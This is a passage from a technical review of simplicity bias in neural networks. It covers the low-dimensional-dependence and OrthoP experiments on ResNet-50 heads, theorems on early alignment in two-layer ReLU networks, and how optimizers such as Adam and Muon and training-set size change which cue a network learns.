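| x₁ = 7 | 1 | 0.24 |
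| x₁ = −7 | −0.17 | −1 |

As γ increases, with d much larger than γ, the two mixed outputs approach 0.19 and −0.19. The linear coordinate accounts for about 60% of the output and the slabs for about 40%. Randomizing the slabs would leave accuracy and AUC at 1 but change the distribution of the outputs. Randomizing the linear coordinate would reduce the AUC to 3/4, rather than the 1/2 expected if the network ignored the slabs.

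The slabs also shift the decision boundary. The prediction changes sign at some x₁ between 0 and 0.73 when the slab values come from a negative example, and near x₁ = −0.68γ when they come from a positive one. The predicted label follows the linear coordinate on mixed inputs because its values, ±γ, lie beyond both boundaries. The lower limit of 7 on γ comes from the proof, which guarantees a negative prediction only when x₁ is below −0.905γ − 1.905/γ. Morwani and colleagues simplify this bound to −0.95γ, which is valid for γ above about 6.5.

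They also use these boundaries to show that the classifier is fragile. A change of order γ in x₁ alone flips its prediction, while another classifier could withstand much larger perturbations, of order √d. The network can be this fragile without ignoring the slabs. It meets the NeurIPS definition of low-dimensional dependence with ε₁ = 0, but it would fail the preprint's condition on outputs.

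## Measuring low-dimensional dependence in trained networks

The 2023 theorem describes an infinitely wide network whose training has converged. Morwani and colleagues also trained networks of ordinary size on image data and measured how many input directions determine their predictions. On two-class data, one to six directions out of 2,048 largely determined the predicted label, but the other directions still affected the output.

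### Networks and data

The inputs are not pixels. Each image first passes through ResNet-50, a deep network already trained to classify the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, which turns the image into 2,048 numbers. Morwani and colleagues keep this network frozen and train only a head on top of it, with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units. They use four main datasets:

- Imagenette, which has ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart
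- binary Imagenette, which keeps two of them, tench (a fish) and English springer (a dog)
- Waterbirds, which shows water birds and land birds, usually but not always against the matching background
- MNIST-CIFAR, the joined images of Shah and colleagues, in which a handwritten 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a truck

They also use the full ImageNet, with a head of 8,000 units.

### Finding the directions a head uses

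The hidden units receive the input x only through Wx, where W is the matrix of first-layer weights. A singular value decomposition splits W into perpendicular input directions, and the singular value σᵢ of each direction measures how strongly W responds to it. If pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σⱼσⱼ² is the share of direction i, the effective rank of W is

exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ).

A matrix that responds equally to k directions and not at all to the rest has an effective rank of k. If one direction has 90% of the total and 99 others share the remainder equally, the effective rank is about 2.2.

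In the rich regime, the effective rank fell sharply during training. Morwani and colleagues therefore defined P as the projection onto the top few singular directions of W. With two or three hidden layers, the rank also fell, but less in the early layers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports a similar decline in nearly all the weight matrices of four larger networks, trained on images, speech and text. Stronger weight decay made the decline steeper.

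Weight decay may also explain part of the result for the heads. Morwani and colleagues used validation accuracy to choose between no weight decay and a value of 0.0001. In the rich regime, with peak learning rates of 0.5 or 1, momentum of 0.9 and 20,000 steps, a weight decay of 0.0001 would by itself shrink any unused part of the initial weights by a factor of roughly 150 to 22,000. In the lazy regime, with peak learning rates of 0.01 or 0.05, the factor would be at most 1.7.

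The effective rank did stay high in the lazy regime, so the singular directions of W do not reveal which inputs matter. Morwani and colleagues instead fix the number of directions and search for the P that minimizes the average of

L(f(Px), y) + λ L(f(P⊥x), uniform),

where L is the cross-entropy loss and "uniform" gives every class the same probability. The head f stays unchanged. The first term favors directions that are enough for a correct prediction, and the second favors leaving only uninformative ones outside P. Such a P can exist even when W has high rank, because the linear parts of all the hidden units add up to a function of one direction in a two-class problem.

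### Mixing two inputs

Morwani and colleagues give the head mixed inputs Px + P⊥x′, made from two random examples. They report how often the predicted label differs from the one for x, which shows the effect of swapping the other directions, and how often it differs from the one for x′, which shows the effect of swapping P. They also give the relative change in the output, which is the length of the change in the output vector divided by the vector's original length. The results for the rich regime are:

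| Dataset | Directions in P | Labels changed, other directions swapped | Labels changed, P swapped | Output change, other directions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Imagenette | 1 | 6.4% | 47.0% | 29% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 12.0% | 89.9% | 34% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 6.8% | 36.0% | 25% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 5.4% | 45.2% | 39% |
| ImageNet | 150 | 13.1% | 99.8% | 16% |

If the predictions depended only on P, swapping P would change about 50% of predicted labels with two equally common classes, 90% with ten and 99.9% with 1,000. For Waterbirds, the figure would be about 36%, because fewer than a quarter of the birds are water birds. The measured values are all close to these percentages.

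Low-dimensional dependence is weaker in the outputs. On binary Imagenette, swapping P changes the output by 92%, while swapping the other directions changes it by 29%. The head therefore satisfies the NeurIPS definition of low-dimensional dependence with ε₁ of about 0.06, but only loosely satisfies the preprint's condition that the outputs be nearly equal.

The label changes also show that the heads use some class information outside P. Suppose the head for binary Imagenette predicts the two classes equally often. If the label changes, which occur in 6.35% of cases, were unrelated to x′, the label of the mixed input would differ from that of x′ in 50% of cases. The measured rate is 47.02%, which implies that about 73% of the changes were to the class predicted for x′. The same calculation for MNIST-CIFAR gives about 95%.

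In the lazy regime, the results vary more. On MNIST-CIFAR, two directions are almost sufficient, since swapping the rest of the input changes only 0.5% of predicted labels. On Waterbirds, swapping everything outside a six-dimensional P changes 20.7% of predicted labels, more than half as many as swapping the entire input would change. The output changes range from 25% to 56%.

### Training a second head on the other directions

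Morwani and colleagues test whether the other directions could have helped by training a second head on P⊥x, the input with the first head's directions removed. They call this procedure OrthoP, for orthogonal projection.

The second head is usually almost as accurate as the first. In the rich regime, its accuracy is lower by 2.0 percentage points on binary Imagenette, 0.4 on Waterbirds, 0.7 on MNIST-CIFAR and 2.4 on ImageNet. The drop is larger on Imagenette, from 79.7% to 71.9%. In the lazy regime, the drop is at most 3.0 points on any dataset, and on ImageNet it is 0.5 points after removing 200 directions.

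The Waterbirds accuracies are weak evidence about which cue either head uses. Morwani and colleagues weight the accuracy on each combination of bird and background by its share of the training set, where most birds appear on matching backgrounds, so two heads that both relied on the background could score well. Separate accuracies for the minority groups, in which the background matches the wrong class, would show whether the heads relied on it.

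OrthoP can also be used to build an ensemble. Mistake diversity measures how little two models' errors overlap. It is 1 minus the fraction of the more accurate model's errors that the other model also gets wrong. The table compares a pair of independently trained heads with a pair consisting of a head and its OrthoP successor. The last column gives the correlation between the outputs of the OrthoP pair within each class.

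| Dataset | Mistake diversity, independent pair | Mistake diversity, OrthoP pair | Output correlation, OrthoP pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Imagenette | 3.9% | 21.2% | 90.9% |
| Imagenette | 6.6% | 11.4% | 91.0% |
| Waterbirds | 2.9% | 14.5% | 93.8% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 0.0% | 5.6% | 78.7% |
| ImageNet | 7.0% | 12.3% | 92.5% |

Independent heads make nearly the same mistakes, and their outputs have a correlation above 99% on every dataset. OrthoP increases diversity, but the two heads still share most of their errors. The MNIST-CIFAR figure is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points across runs, because the heads make very few mistakes on that dataset.

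The correlations of 79% to 94% are far above the zero that the theory predicts. Morwani and colleagues prove that under the independent features model, the first network depends only on the linear coordinate and its OrthoP successor depends only on the others, so the two outputs are independent within each class. The high correlations mean either that the features of real images are strongly related or that the second head recovers much of the same information from other directions.

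Morwani and colleagues then add Gaussian noise to the 2,048 features and average the outputs of two heads. The OrthoP pair keeps its accuracy much better than an independent pair as the noise increases. This is expected if the two OrthoP heads use perpendicular directions, because the noise in those directions is independent. The best weighted average then improves the signal-to-noise ratio over that of the first head alone by a factor of √(1 + r²), where r is the gap between the classes along the second direction divided by the gap along the first. The improvement is 41% when the gaps are equal. Two heads that use the same direction also share its noise, so averaging them doesn't help. The OrthoP result therefore shows that the second head uses another direction, but that direction need not represent a different property of the image. The noise is also added to the features rather than the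 images, so the test does not cover blur, new backgrounds or other changes to the images.

The OrthoP ensembles were about as robust as those from Evading-SB, an earlier method that trains models together and penalizes them for having similar input gradients. Mistake diversity was also similar on Imagenette and Waterbirds, but on ImageNet it was 12.3% for OrthoP and 5.0% for Evading-SB. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) had already criticized the gradient penalty because gradients can be orthogonal and still encode identical information.

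### Few directions do not mean few cues

A small P is weaker evidence of simplicity bias than it appears, because every linear classifier for two classes depends on exactly one direction, however many features it uses. Suppose all 2,048 features equal the label y, and a linear classifier sums them with unequal weights. Its output depends only on the input's component along the weight vector w, so it passes the mixing test with k = 1. After that component is removed, some features still equal nonzero multiples of y, so a second model can classify every example from them. The classifier therefore satisfies all three conditions for low-dimensional dependence even though it uses every feature.

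The ranks in the experiments fit this explanation. A linear rule needs one direction for two classes and at most nine for ten classes. ImageNet is more informative because a linear rule for 1,000 classes could use up to 999 directions, but 150 nearly determined the label in the test.

A small P also doesn't prove that the cue is linear. The slab rule |x₂| > 1/2 is nonlinear but depends on only one direction, and an XOR rule, also nonlinear, depends on two. To check the shape of the boundary, Morwani and colleagues measure how accurately a linear classifier reproduces the head's predictions in the plane spanned by the top two singular directions. The accuracy is 96.1% for the first head and 95.3% for the second on binary Imagenette, and 97.3% and 93.2% on Waterbirds.

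The first heads thus have nearly straight boundaries, as the theorem would suggest. The second heads do too, at least in that plane. On the theorem's data they would need bent boundaries, because removing the one linear coordinate leaves only coordinates that require them. Removing the first head's directions from the image features evidently leaves other linear cues.

ResNet-50's original training makes this likely, because the network's last layer is a linear classifier on the same 2,048 features. Training therefore shaped those features to make the ImageNet classes, including tench and English springer, linearly separable. It is unknown whether the features also contain a strong nonlinear cue. The experiments therefore suggest that the trained networks prefer a few directions over others that also predict the label, but they do not directly test a linear cue against a nonlinear one. Morwani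 and colleagues defend the setting by noting that developers often adapt a large pretrained model to a new task by training a small head.

### Later criticism and tests

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) groups low-dimensional projections with other measures that it criticizes for relying on carefully controlled datasets and on model performance. The objection about datasets fits MNIST-CIFAR better than ImageNet. The objection about performance is accurate, because the definition depends on how well a second model trains. The paper proposes a measure based on the frequencies in a model's response to its input.

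*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* contains the closest test of OrthoP's idea in networks trained from scratch. It trains four-layer networks directly on the MNIST-CIFAR images in successive rounds, preventing each network from using the top three singular directions of earlier networks' weight matrices. In the first round, exchanging the digits between classes raises the error rate to nearly 100%, while exchanging the photographs has no effect. The next networks learn increasingly fine details of the digits rather than the photographs. Exchanging the photographs raises the error rate above 60% only in late rounds.

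The digit, which people would call a single cue, can therefore occupy many directions. If the same is true of the ResNet-50 features, the second OrthoP head on MNIST-CIFAR may still depend on the digit after one direction is removed. Exchanging only the digits or only the photographs would show whether it does.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* also tests ensembles of ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, where the method added no diversity. A linear classifier using the features of a whole ensemble reached 30.4% accuracy on a different image task with the barred directions and 29.8% with ordinary random restarts. The difference is probably small because a network can store the same feature in rearranged, perpendicular weights. Directly penalizing similar representations raised the accuracy to 35.7%, but this penalty did not help in language models.

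The thesis extends the criticism to OrthoP, which it calls a naive projection that does not use singular directions and is easy to fool in high dimensions. The claim about singular directions is wrong for the rich regime, where Morwani and colleagues remove the top ones. The concern about high dimensions still applies, and the strong correlation between the outputs of OrthoP pairs is consistent with it.

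## The 2024 extension to data that no linear rule separates

The proofs that training ends in a linear rule all assume that a linear rule fits the data. Tsoy and Konstantinov dropped this assumption and proved that when a two-layer network is trained from small initial weights, its hidden units' weights still cluster around a few directions, however many hidden units it has. These directions can correspond to a linear or a nonlinear cue, depending on the data.

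### The fastest-growing units

Tsoy and Konstantinov train both layers of a network without biases, using gradient flow on the logistic loss. Each unit's output weight starts at the same size as its hidden weight vector. They smooth out the kink in the ReLU by averaging the function over tiny shifts of the input, but their experiments use the ordinary ReLU.

As in the 2021 proof, each unit's weights at first change according to G, the correlation between the unit's output and the label. Let s be the sign of a unit's output weight and ŵ the direction of its hidden weights. The direction moves on the unit sphere to increase sG, and the unit's size grows at the exponential rate sG(ŵ). When the data are not symmetric, G can have several peaks of different heights, and units at the highest peaks grow fastest.

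Theorem 4.1 describes the network at time (1/λ) ln(r/σ), where λ is the largest value of |G| on the unit sphere, σ is the initial scale and r is a larger scale that is still small. In the limit of small r, with σ shrinking faster than r, "prominent" units point along a global extremum of G, where |G| = λ, and have sizes proportional to r. All other units are negligible in comparison. The extrema depend only on the data. Width affects only the chance that at least one unit ends up pointing along a given extremum, and the number of units needed for a success probability of 1 − δ grows like log(1/δ).

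The initial weights may have to be extremely small for this separation to matter. Suppose a second peak is 90% as high as the first. While units at the first peak grow by a factor of r/σ, those at the second grow by (r/σ)^0.9. If the first group's weights grow from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻², they end up only 2.5 times as large as the second group's. To end up 100 times as large, they would have to grow by a factor of 10²⁰. In an ordinary training run, two peaks of similar height would therefore both influence the trained network.

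Theorem 4.4 continues the analysis until the weights reach a size that does not shrink with σ. Prominent units at the same extremum behave like one larger unit, so if G has p global extrema, the whole network stays close to a network with p units. When the weights reach a size of order √ε, for small ε, their directions have moved by at most ε. This step requires that no training point is nearly perpendicular to an extremum, because otherwise a slight turn in a unit's direction could switch the unit on or off at that point.

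### XOR-like data and the four-unit assumption

To follow training to its end, Tsoy and Konstantinov turn to a specific dataset. In the first two coordinates, positive examples cluster around (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and negative ones around (0, 1) and (0, −1). This is the XOR rule rotated by 45°. If every example sits exactly at the center of its cluster,

G(w) = (|w₁| − |w₂|)/8,

which is largest along the two positive directions and smallest along the two negative ones. The same four extrema remain when the clusters have a radius of up to about 1/6. With m units and tight clusters, the network finds all four with a probability of at least about 1 − 4(3/4)^m, which is 98.7% for 20 units.

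The wide network then behaves like a network with four units. Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that this small network converges to four equally large units pointing exactly along the four directions. Given this assumption, they prove that the wide network converges to the same function if its initial weights are small enough.

They support the assumption with two partial proofs and simulations. If the cluster radius is at most about 0.01 and the four initial sizes are within a factor of 1,000 of one another, the small network eventually classifies every training point correctly, with outputs above 4.67 in absolute value. When the number of training points n is at most 74, outputs this large bring the loss below (ln 2)/n, so the weights must converge in direction to a stationary point of the normalized margin. The assumed limit is a strict local maximum of that margin, but there is no proof that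 training reaches it. In the simulations, the four sizes started at 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷, in three different orders, and became almost equal.

Complete proofs are hard to obtain even for very small networks. In *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026) follow the whole course of training on a 3-slab with three points, −1, 0 and 1. Their network, φ(wx + b) + φ(−wx + b) + g, has three trainable parameters and two units that share their weights. Gradient descent converges to the slab rule with its boundary at |x| = 1/2 from some starting points and gets stuck from others.

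Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that the bias strengthens late in training. In the middle of training, the prominent units may still be slightly off the four directions. If the assumption holds, these deviations later vanish and the remaining units become negligible relative to the prominent ones. In an experiment with 4,096 units, nearly all ended up along the four extrema, and the few exceptions had smaller weights. When the researchers reduced the angle between the positive and negative clusters to 60°, the units again aligned with the extrema of G. These extrema were now perpendicular to the opposite class instead of pointing at their own class.

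In this work, "simplicity bias" means dependence on a few directions. In the XOR case, the network learns a nonlinear rule and does not neglect any useful cue. The symmetry conditions guarantee that swapping the first two coordinates of any training point gives another training point with the opposite label and the same remaining coordinates, so the remaining coordinates carry no information about the label.

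### Features from the middle of training

If late training suppresses everything except the simplest features, a network stopped earlier should adapt better to a new task. Tsoy and Konstantinov tested this on the images that Shah and colleagues made by joining digits and photographs, using all ten classes. They paired the digits and photographs at random in the test images.

They trained ResNet-18, a deep image network, for 256 epochs (passes through the training set), with initial weights 1/32 of the usual size. At intervals, they fitted a logistic regression to predict the class of the photograph from the network's last-layer features for the test images. This measures how well the harder cue can still be predicted from those features.

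With light regularization (a small penalty on large regression weights), accuracy fell by 8.1 ± 0.8 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256. Features from the middle of training therefore transferred better than later ones. But the best accuracy in any version was only about 45%, compared with about 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone. The same features predicted the digit with about 99% accuracy.

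Without regularization, the regression no longer showed the late drop, but its weights were about 50 times as large. The network had kept its information about the photographs, but at a much smaller scale. This agrees with the theory, in which the prominent features outgrow the others without erasing them. However, the researchers trained with a weight decay of 0.0005, which is absent from the theory. At their learning rates, weight decay alone would shrink weights by a factor of more than a million between epochs 64 and 256 if the loss no longer affected them. A run without weight decay would distinguish between the two explanations.

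The theorems also do not cover a network as deep as ResNet-18. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) describes extending early alignment to more than two layers as a wide-open problem.

When training started from weights of the usual size, the drop was 6.4 points, with an uncertainty of 2.4. Tsoy and Konstantinov take the smaller drop as a sign that training closer to the lazy regime helps, but the difference from 8.1 points is within the uncertainty. Changing the data had a clearer effect. When 5% of the training digits did not match their photographs, the late drop disappeared, although the network still relied mainly on the digits. A plausible reason for the change is that the digits no longer explained every label, so the photographs remained useful throughout training.

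### Regression that stops short of fitting every sample

The XOR network fits all its training data. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, show that in regression, early alignment can prevent this, no matter how wide the network is. Their labels follow a linear rule with noise, y = β·x + η, for inputs x with d coordinates. They train a ReLU network without biases by gradient flow on the squared loss. A wide enough network could fit every noisy label, but once the number of samples n exceeds a threshold of order d³ log d, training converges to

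f(x) = φ(β₊·x) − φ(−β₋·x).

Here β₊ is the ordinary least-squares fit to the samples with β·x ≥ 0, and β₋ is the fit to the rest. Both approach β as n grows, so the function is nearly linear. The initial scale must be below a limit of order 1/d, and the result holds with probability 1 − O(d²/n + 2^−m) for m units.

The proof starts from the average of yx over the samples that activate a unit. If the input distribution is symmetric, this average is ½Σβ for every unit, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. G is therefore linear except for a sampling error of order √(d log n/n), and with enough samples the units align with only two directions. All units with positive output weights are then active on the same half of the samples and stay that way. Their sum is linear on that half, and a linear function with d coefficients cannot fit n/2 noisy labels. With few samples, the units can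 align with many more directions, of order 2ⁿ for n orthogonal inputs.

The theorem excludes inputs that are nearly perpendicular to β and requires each output weight to start at least twice as large as its hidden weight vector. Boursier and Flammarion dropped both conditions in their experiments, which used Gaussian inputs and 10,000 units. For d = 5, once the training set reached about 3,000 samples, the network no longer fit every label and its test error came close to the noise level. The share of units closely aligned with the least-squares direction (absolute cosine above 0.9) was 31% at 500 samples and 91% at 5,000.

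For d = 10, the network stopped fitting every label at about 10,000 samples but came close to least squares only at about 80,000. These sample sizes are 3.3 and 27 times the threshold for d = 5, while d³ log d grows by a factor of 11 between d = 5 and d = 10. Two values of d are too few to establish how the threshold scales.

Large step sizes are another possible explanation, because they can make a perfect fit unstable. To check this, Boursier and Flammarion resumed training on 8,000 samples and gradually reduced the learning rate to about 10⁻⁸. The training loss stayed near 0.082, so the network had probably settled at an imperfect fit.

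In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for Gaussian inputs, including those nearly perpendicular to β, but without label noise. SGD from small weights brings every unit close to β or −β at any width, even though infinitely many networks with four or more units compute the linear rule exactly with units that point in other directions.

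In both theorems the linear rule is the true rule, so a network that learns it loses no accuracy. Boursier and Flammarion also ran an experiment with labels generated by a ReLU network with five units. With many samples, the trained network again did not fit the noise, but it came close to the best predictor. Failing to fit every sample therefore does not imply that a network has learned a linear rule.

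### When the selected directions are linear cues

When the data contain both kinds of cue, the heights of G's peaks determine which directions grow fastest. Consider the 3-slab data without noise coordinates or biases. The positive points are (γ, 1) and (γ, −1), and the negative point (−γ, 0) counts twice, so that the classes are equally common. For units with positive output weights, the relevant peaks are:

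| Direction | Height of G | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | γ/4 | Linear only |
| (γ, ±1)/√(1 + γ²), for γ below 1 | √(1 + γ²)/8 | Linear and slab |

When γ exceeds 1/√3 (about 0.58), the global extrema of G are the linear directions (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the prominent units ignore the slab. Below this threshold, the prominent units use the slab. At the threshold, the linear gap is about 15% wider than the slab gap. The bias-free network with the largest normalized margin starts to use the slab at the same threshold. With biases, the corresponding value was about 0.30.

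At γ = 0.5, where the two gaps are equal, the linear peak has a height of 0.125 and the slab peak 0.140. Adding noise coordinates does not change these heights, because units at either peak put no weight on the noise. But when there are many noise coordinates, a typical unit starts with too little weight on the slab to reach the higher peak, so it moves to the linear one. Theorem 4.1 still predicts that the slab units dominate if the initial weights are small enough, but growth from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² makes them less than three times as large as the linear units. With ordinary initial weights, the far more numerous linear units can dominate.

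The units that become prominent early in training also do not necessarily determine the final rule. At γ = 0.5, all prominent units have positive output weights and are inactive on the negative point. The network's output on that point is close to 0, so the loss on it remains near ln 2. This loss keeps units along (−1, 0) growing, although they are negligible under Theorem 4.1. These units must eventually become large for the network to classify the negative point correctly.

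A few directions may not be enough to describe the whole network. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on regression data with 25 clusters, where a different coordinate determined the response in each cluster. About 16% of the active ReLU units, and 78% of the active units with the smoother GELU activation, aligned closely with the center and predictive coordinate of a single cluster. Each of these units used a cue that was informative in only one part of the input space.

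## Optimizers, data size and input geometry that change which cue is learned

Most of the results so far describe gradient flow or SGD, at one training-set size, in networks that respond equally to every input direction. Changing any of these conditions can lead a network to use the nonlinear cue. The evidence includes proofs for two-layer networks only for the optimizer, and those proofs cover a narrow setting.

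### Adam on overlapping clusters

*The Rich and the Simple* compares gradient descent with Adam on a softened version of the 3-slab. Positive examples form two Gaussian clusters, one on each side of the x₁ axis, and negative examples form one cluster on the axis. In one simulation, the centers are (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3) for the positive class and (−0.375, 0) for the negative class, and each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.1. The gap between the class centers is twice as wide along x₁ as along x₂.

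The best rule is close to 2x₁ + |x₂| > 0, which bends the same way as the rule with the largest input margin on the slab data. It misclassifies about 0.06% of examples, compared with 0.6% for the boundary x₁ = 0. A rule using x₂ alone would misclassify about 9%, so the nonlinear cue is the weaker of the two here and helps only in combination with x₁.

The theorems assume a two-layer ReLU network with no biases and fixed output weights, trained on unlimited data with no noise coordinates. The loss, −y f(x), is linear in the network's output, so each hidden unit evolves independently of the others throughout training, not only at the start as in the 2021 proof.

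Under gradient flow, units with positive output weights converge to the direction (1, 0) and the others to (−1, 0), so the decision boundary is x₁ = 0. This requires the clusters to be far enough apart and the gap along x₁ to be wide enough relative to the gap along x₂.

The second theorem replaces gradient flow with sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount η, in a direction that depends only on the sign of its gradient. Units with positive output weights now converge to (1, 1)/√2 or (1, −1)/√2, depending on the sign of their initial weight on x₂. The others still converge to (−1, 0). With equal numbers of each kind, the network predicts the sign of 3x₁ + |x₂| near its boundary. This theorem also requires that the initial weights be small and that the clusters not be too far apart.

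Sign descent is Adam without its running averages. Adam divides the average of each weight's recent gradients by their root mean square. Two weights with steady gradients therefore change by about the same amount at each step, even if one gradient is much larger than the other.

### Why equal steps preserve the second coordinate

A unit with a positive output weight is active on nearly all positive examples if its hidden weights point 10° away from the x₁ axis, toward the upper positive cluster. The two positive clusters push its x₂ weight in opposite directions, and these pushes almost cancel, leaving a small net push because the unit is active slightly more often on the upper cluster. With the cluster centers above, the push on the x₁ weight is 31 times as strong as this net push.

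Gradient descent adds the two pushes in that proportion, so the step points only 1.8° from the x₁ axis. The unit turns toward x₁, and the push on x₂ shrinks further. Under sign descent, both weights grow by η, so the step points 45° from the axis. The unit turns away from x₁ until it reaches 45°, where both pushes are still positive.

The rule 3x₁ + |x₂| misclassifies about 0.07% of examples, so it should be about 0.55 percentage points more accurate than the boundary x₁ = 0. The simulation with Adam found exactly that difference. But most of this advantage depends on the network having no biases. With a bias, a linear rule could move its threshold to x₁ = −0.075 and reduce its error to about 0.13%, and the bent boundary would then be less than 0.1 percentage points more accurate.

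The mechanism also depends on how the cues line up with the input coordinates. If the data were rotated by 45°, so that the linear cue lay along (1, 1), the push on the same unit would have two positive coordinates of nearly equal size. Sign descent would make them equal and so step exactly along the linear cue. This may help explain why Shah and colleagues, who randomly rotated their slab data, found that networks trained with Adam relied on the simplest cue as completely as those trained with SGD.

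Gradient descent can also leave some weight on x₂. When the clusters shrink to single points and the ratio of gaps stays the same, it does so in about 15% of all units in an infinitely wide network. The share is about 30% under sign descent or Adam with long running averages. The 30% result is the only one of the theorems that covers Adam with its running averages.

### Experiments with Adam

The difference between Adam and gradient descent persists but is small when the simulations use the logistic loss and a finite sample. With 5,000 examples and 1,000 hidden units, Adam was 0.32 percentage points more accurate than gradient descent. Moving the clusters closer together increased the gap to about 0.6 points. In a 20-dimensional version with 500 units, the gap was 0.2 points. Adam learned a less bent boundary when trained on batches of 50 examples than when trained on all the data at once.

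*The Rich and the Simple* also reports larger differences on images and text:

| Test | Network | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with the color of a patch switched | Two-layer | 66.6% | 86% |
| Boolean features | Three-layer | 89.6% | 97.9% |
| Joined digits and photographs, worst group | ResNet-18 | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | Pretrained ResNet-50 | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| CelebA (hair color), worst group | Pretrained ResNet-50 | 67.6% | 77.2% |
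| MultiNLI (sentence pairs), worst group | Pretrained BERT | 65.9% | 71.2% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments), worst group | Pretrained BERT | 62.9% | 66.3% |

The first test is closest to the theory. During training, a red patch marks images of 0 and a green patch marks images of 1 and 2, so color predicts the class perfectly. After the colors are switched, only the digit's shape gives the right answer. A linear classifier agreed with 95.5% of the SGD-trained network's predictions and 84% of the Adam-trained network's.

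The worst-group score is the network's accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut it handles worst. In the joined training images, the photograph always matches the label and the digit matches it 95% of the time. The network trained with Adam scored 14.2%, far above the 0.8% with SGD but well below the 50% expected from random guessing. It therefore still followed the digit in most cases where the digit and photograph conflicted. When the digit matched the label in 99% of the training examples, both scores were below 1%.

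A network can contain information about the photograph without using it. When the researchers refitted only the last layer on balanced data, worst-group accuracy rose to 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam. So Adam's advantage comes partly from the hidden features, not only from how the last layer weights them.

Adam's benchmark gains over SGD depend on tuning. The best values of Adam's averaging parameters were 0.5 or nearly zero, compared with the usual 0.9 and 0.999. These lower values bring Adam closer to sign descent. With the usual values and smaller batches, the gain was about half a point on CelebA and 26 points on CivilComments. But SGD's average accuracy on CivilComments was also 11 points lower, so the larger gap partly reflects poorer training overall. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the two optimizers' uncertainty ranges overlap.

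Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026) found in *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* that larger learning rates and smaller batches make SGD rely less on shortcuts, and that full-batch gradient descent lacks this benefit. They proved the effect for linear models and observed it in deep networks. A comparison between Adam and SGD can therefore depend on the learning rate and batch size chosen for each.

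### Muon and the order of learning

Muon, a newer optimizer, averages each layer's recent gradient matrices. The average is a sum of singular components, each with its own strength, and Muon sets all the nonzero strengths to approximately 1. Rotating the inputs rotates this update in the same way, so Muon's effect, unlike Adam's, does not depend on the coordinate axes.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) argue in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that Muon removes the order in which gradient descent learns. Their theory covers spectral gradient descent, which is Muon without momentum, on a network with two linear layers that must learn the singular components of the correlation between inputs and outputs. From small weights, gradient flow learns these components one by one, strongest first, and a component of strength s takes a time proportional to 1/s. Spectral gradient descent makes all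 components grow at the same speed, so each is complete after a time proportional to √s.

In deep linear networks, gradient flow takes four times as long to learn a component of strength 1 as one of strength 4. Spectral descent learns the weaker component first, in half the time it needs for the stronger one. Both results have been proved, and Dragutinović and colleagues credit them to earlier work. Deep linear networks cannot compute a slab or XOR rule, so the theory covers only competition between linear cues of different strengths.

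The evidence for nonlinear networks is experimental. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a convolutional network with SGD and another with Muon on handwritten digits with one extra bright pixel, whose position also indicated the class. They tested both networks on images where the pixel and the digit indicated different classes. The SGD-trained network more often predicted the digit's class, and the Muon-trained network more often predicted the pixel's class.

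SGD preferred the digit, which most people would call more complex than the pixel, a linear cue. This is probably because the digit produces the stronger signal. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, the ranking reversed, and Muon reached higher accuracy on digits without the pixel. This matches the slab calculations, in which a wide enough slab gap can outweigh the advantage of a linear cue. SGD also outperformed Adam in one version of the test, which weakens the claim that Adam protects against shortcuts in general. These comparisons use the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, and achieving that accuracy in practice requires knowing when to stop training.

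A network that learns everything at once can also miss a rule that several tasks share. In another experiment, a network of linear layers connected seven input sources to seven output domains, with the same mapping for every pairing. Training covered 14 of the 49 pairings. With SGD, the network was also correct on the other 35, but with spectral descent it learned the 14 training pairings separately and failed on the rest.

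### More training examples

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* treats the choice of cue as a problem of data compression. To transmit the labels of N examples, a sender can first describe a prediction rule p and then correct its mistakes. Apart from a constant, the expected cost in bits is

L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the length of the description and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label compared with the true probabilities. A simple rule has a small L, and an accurate one has a small D. The complex rule becomes cheaper when N exceeds

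(L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex).

For example, suppose a digit's color matches the label in 75% of cases and its shape always does. Encoding the labels then takes 0.81 more bits per example with color than with shape. If the shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the color rule, the switch from color to shape happens at about 1,230 examples.

To estimate L, the researchers train networks on one cue alone, using larger and larger samples, and add up the extra loss on new examples before the networks learn the cue. A cue therefore counts as simple if a network learns it from few examples.

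They tested the prediction on colored digits, using networks with two hidden layers of 256 units trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. As the sample grew, the networks switched from using color to using shape. Across versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although the networks changed gradually rather than all at once. This close agreement is partly expected, because the prediction uses measurements of how many examples the same kind of network needs to learn each cue. There is also no proof that gradient training minimizes the total cost.

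A larger sample can favor the less reliable cue. In another version, the digit predicted the wrong label in 15% of cases. The color combined with a hidden pattern in the last column of pixels predicted the label perfectly, but only in the training environments. With enough data, the networks switched from the digit to this combination. Increasing the number of patterns they had to memorize delayed the switch.

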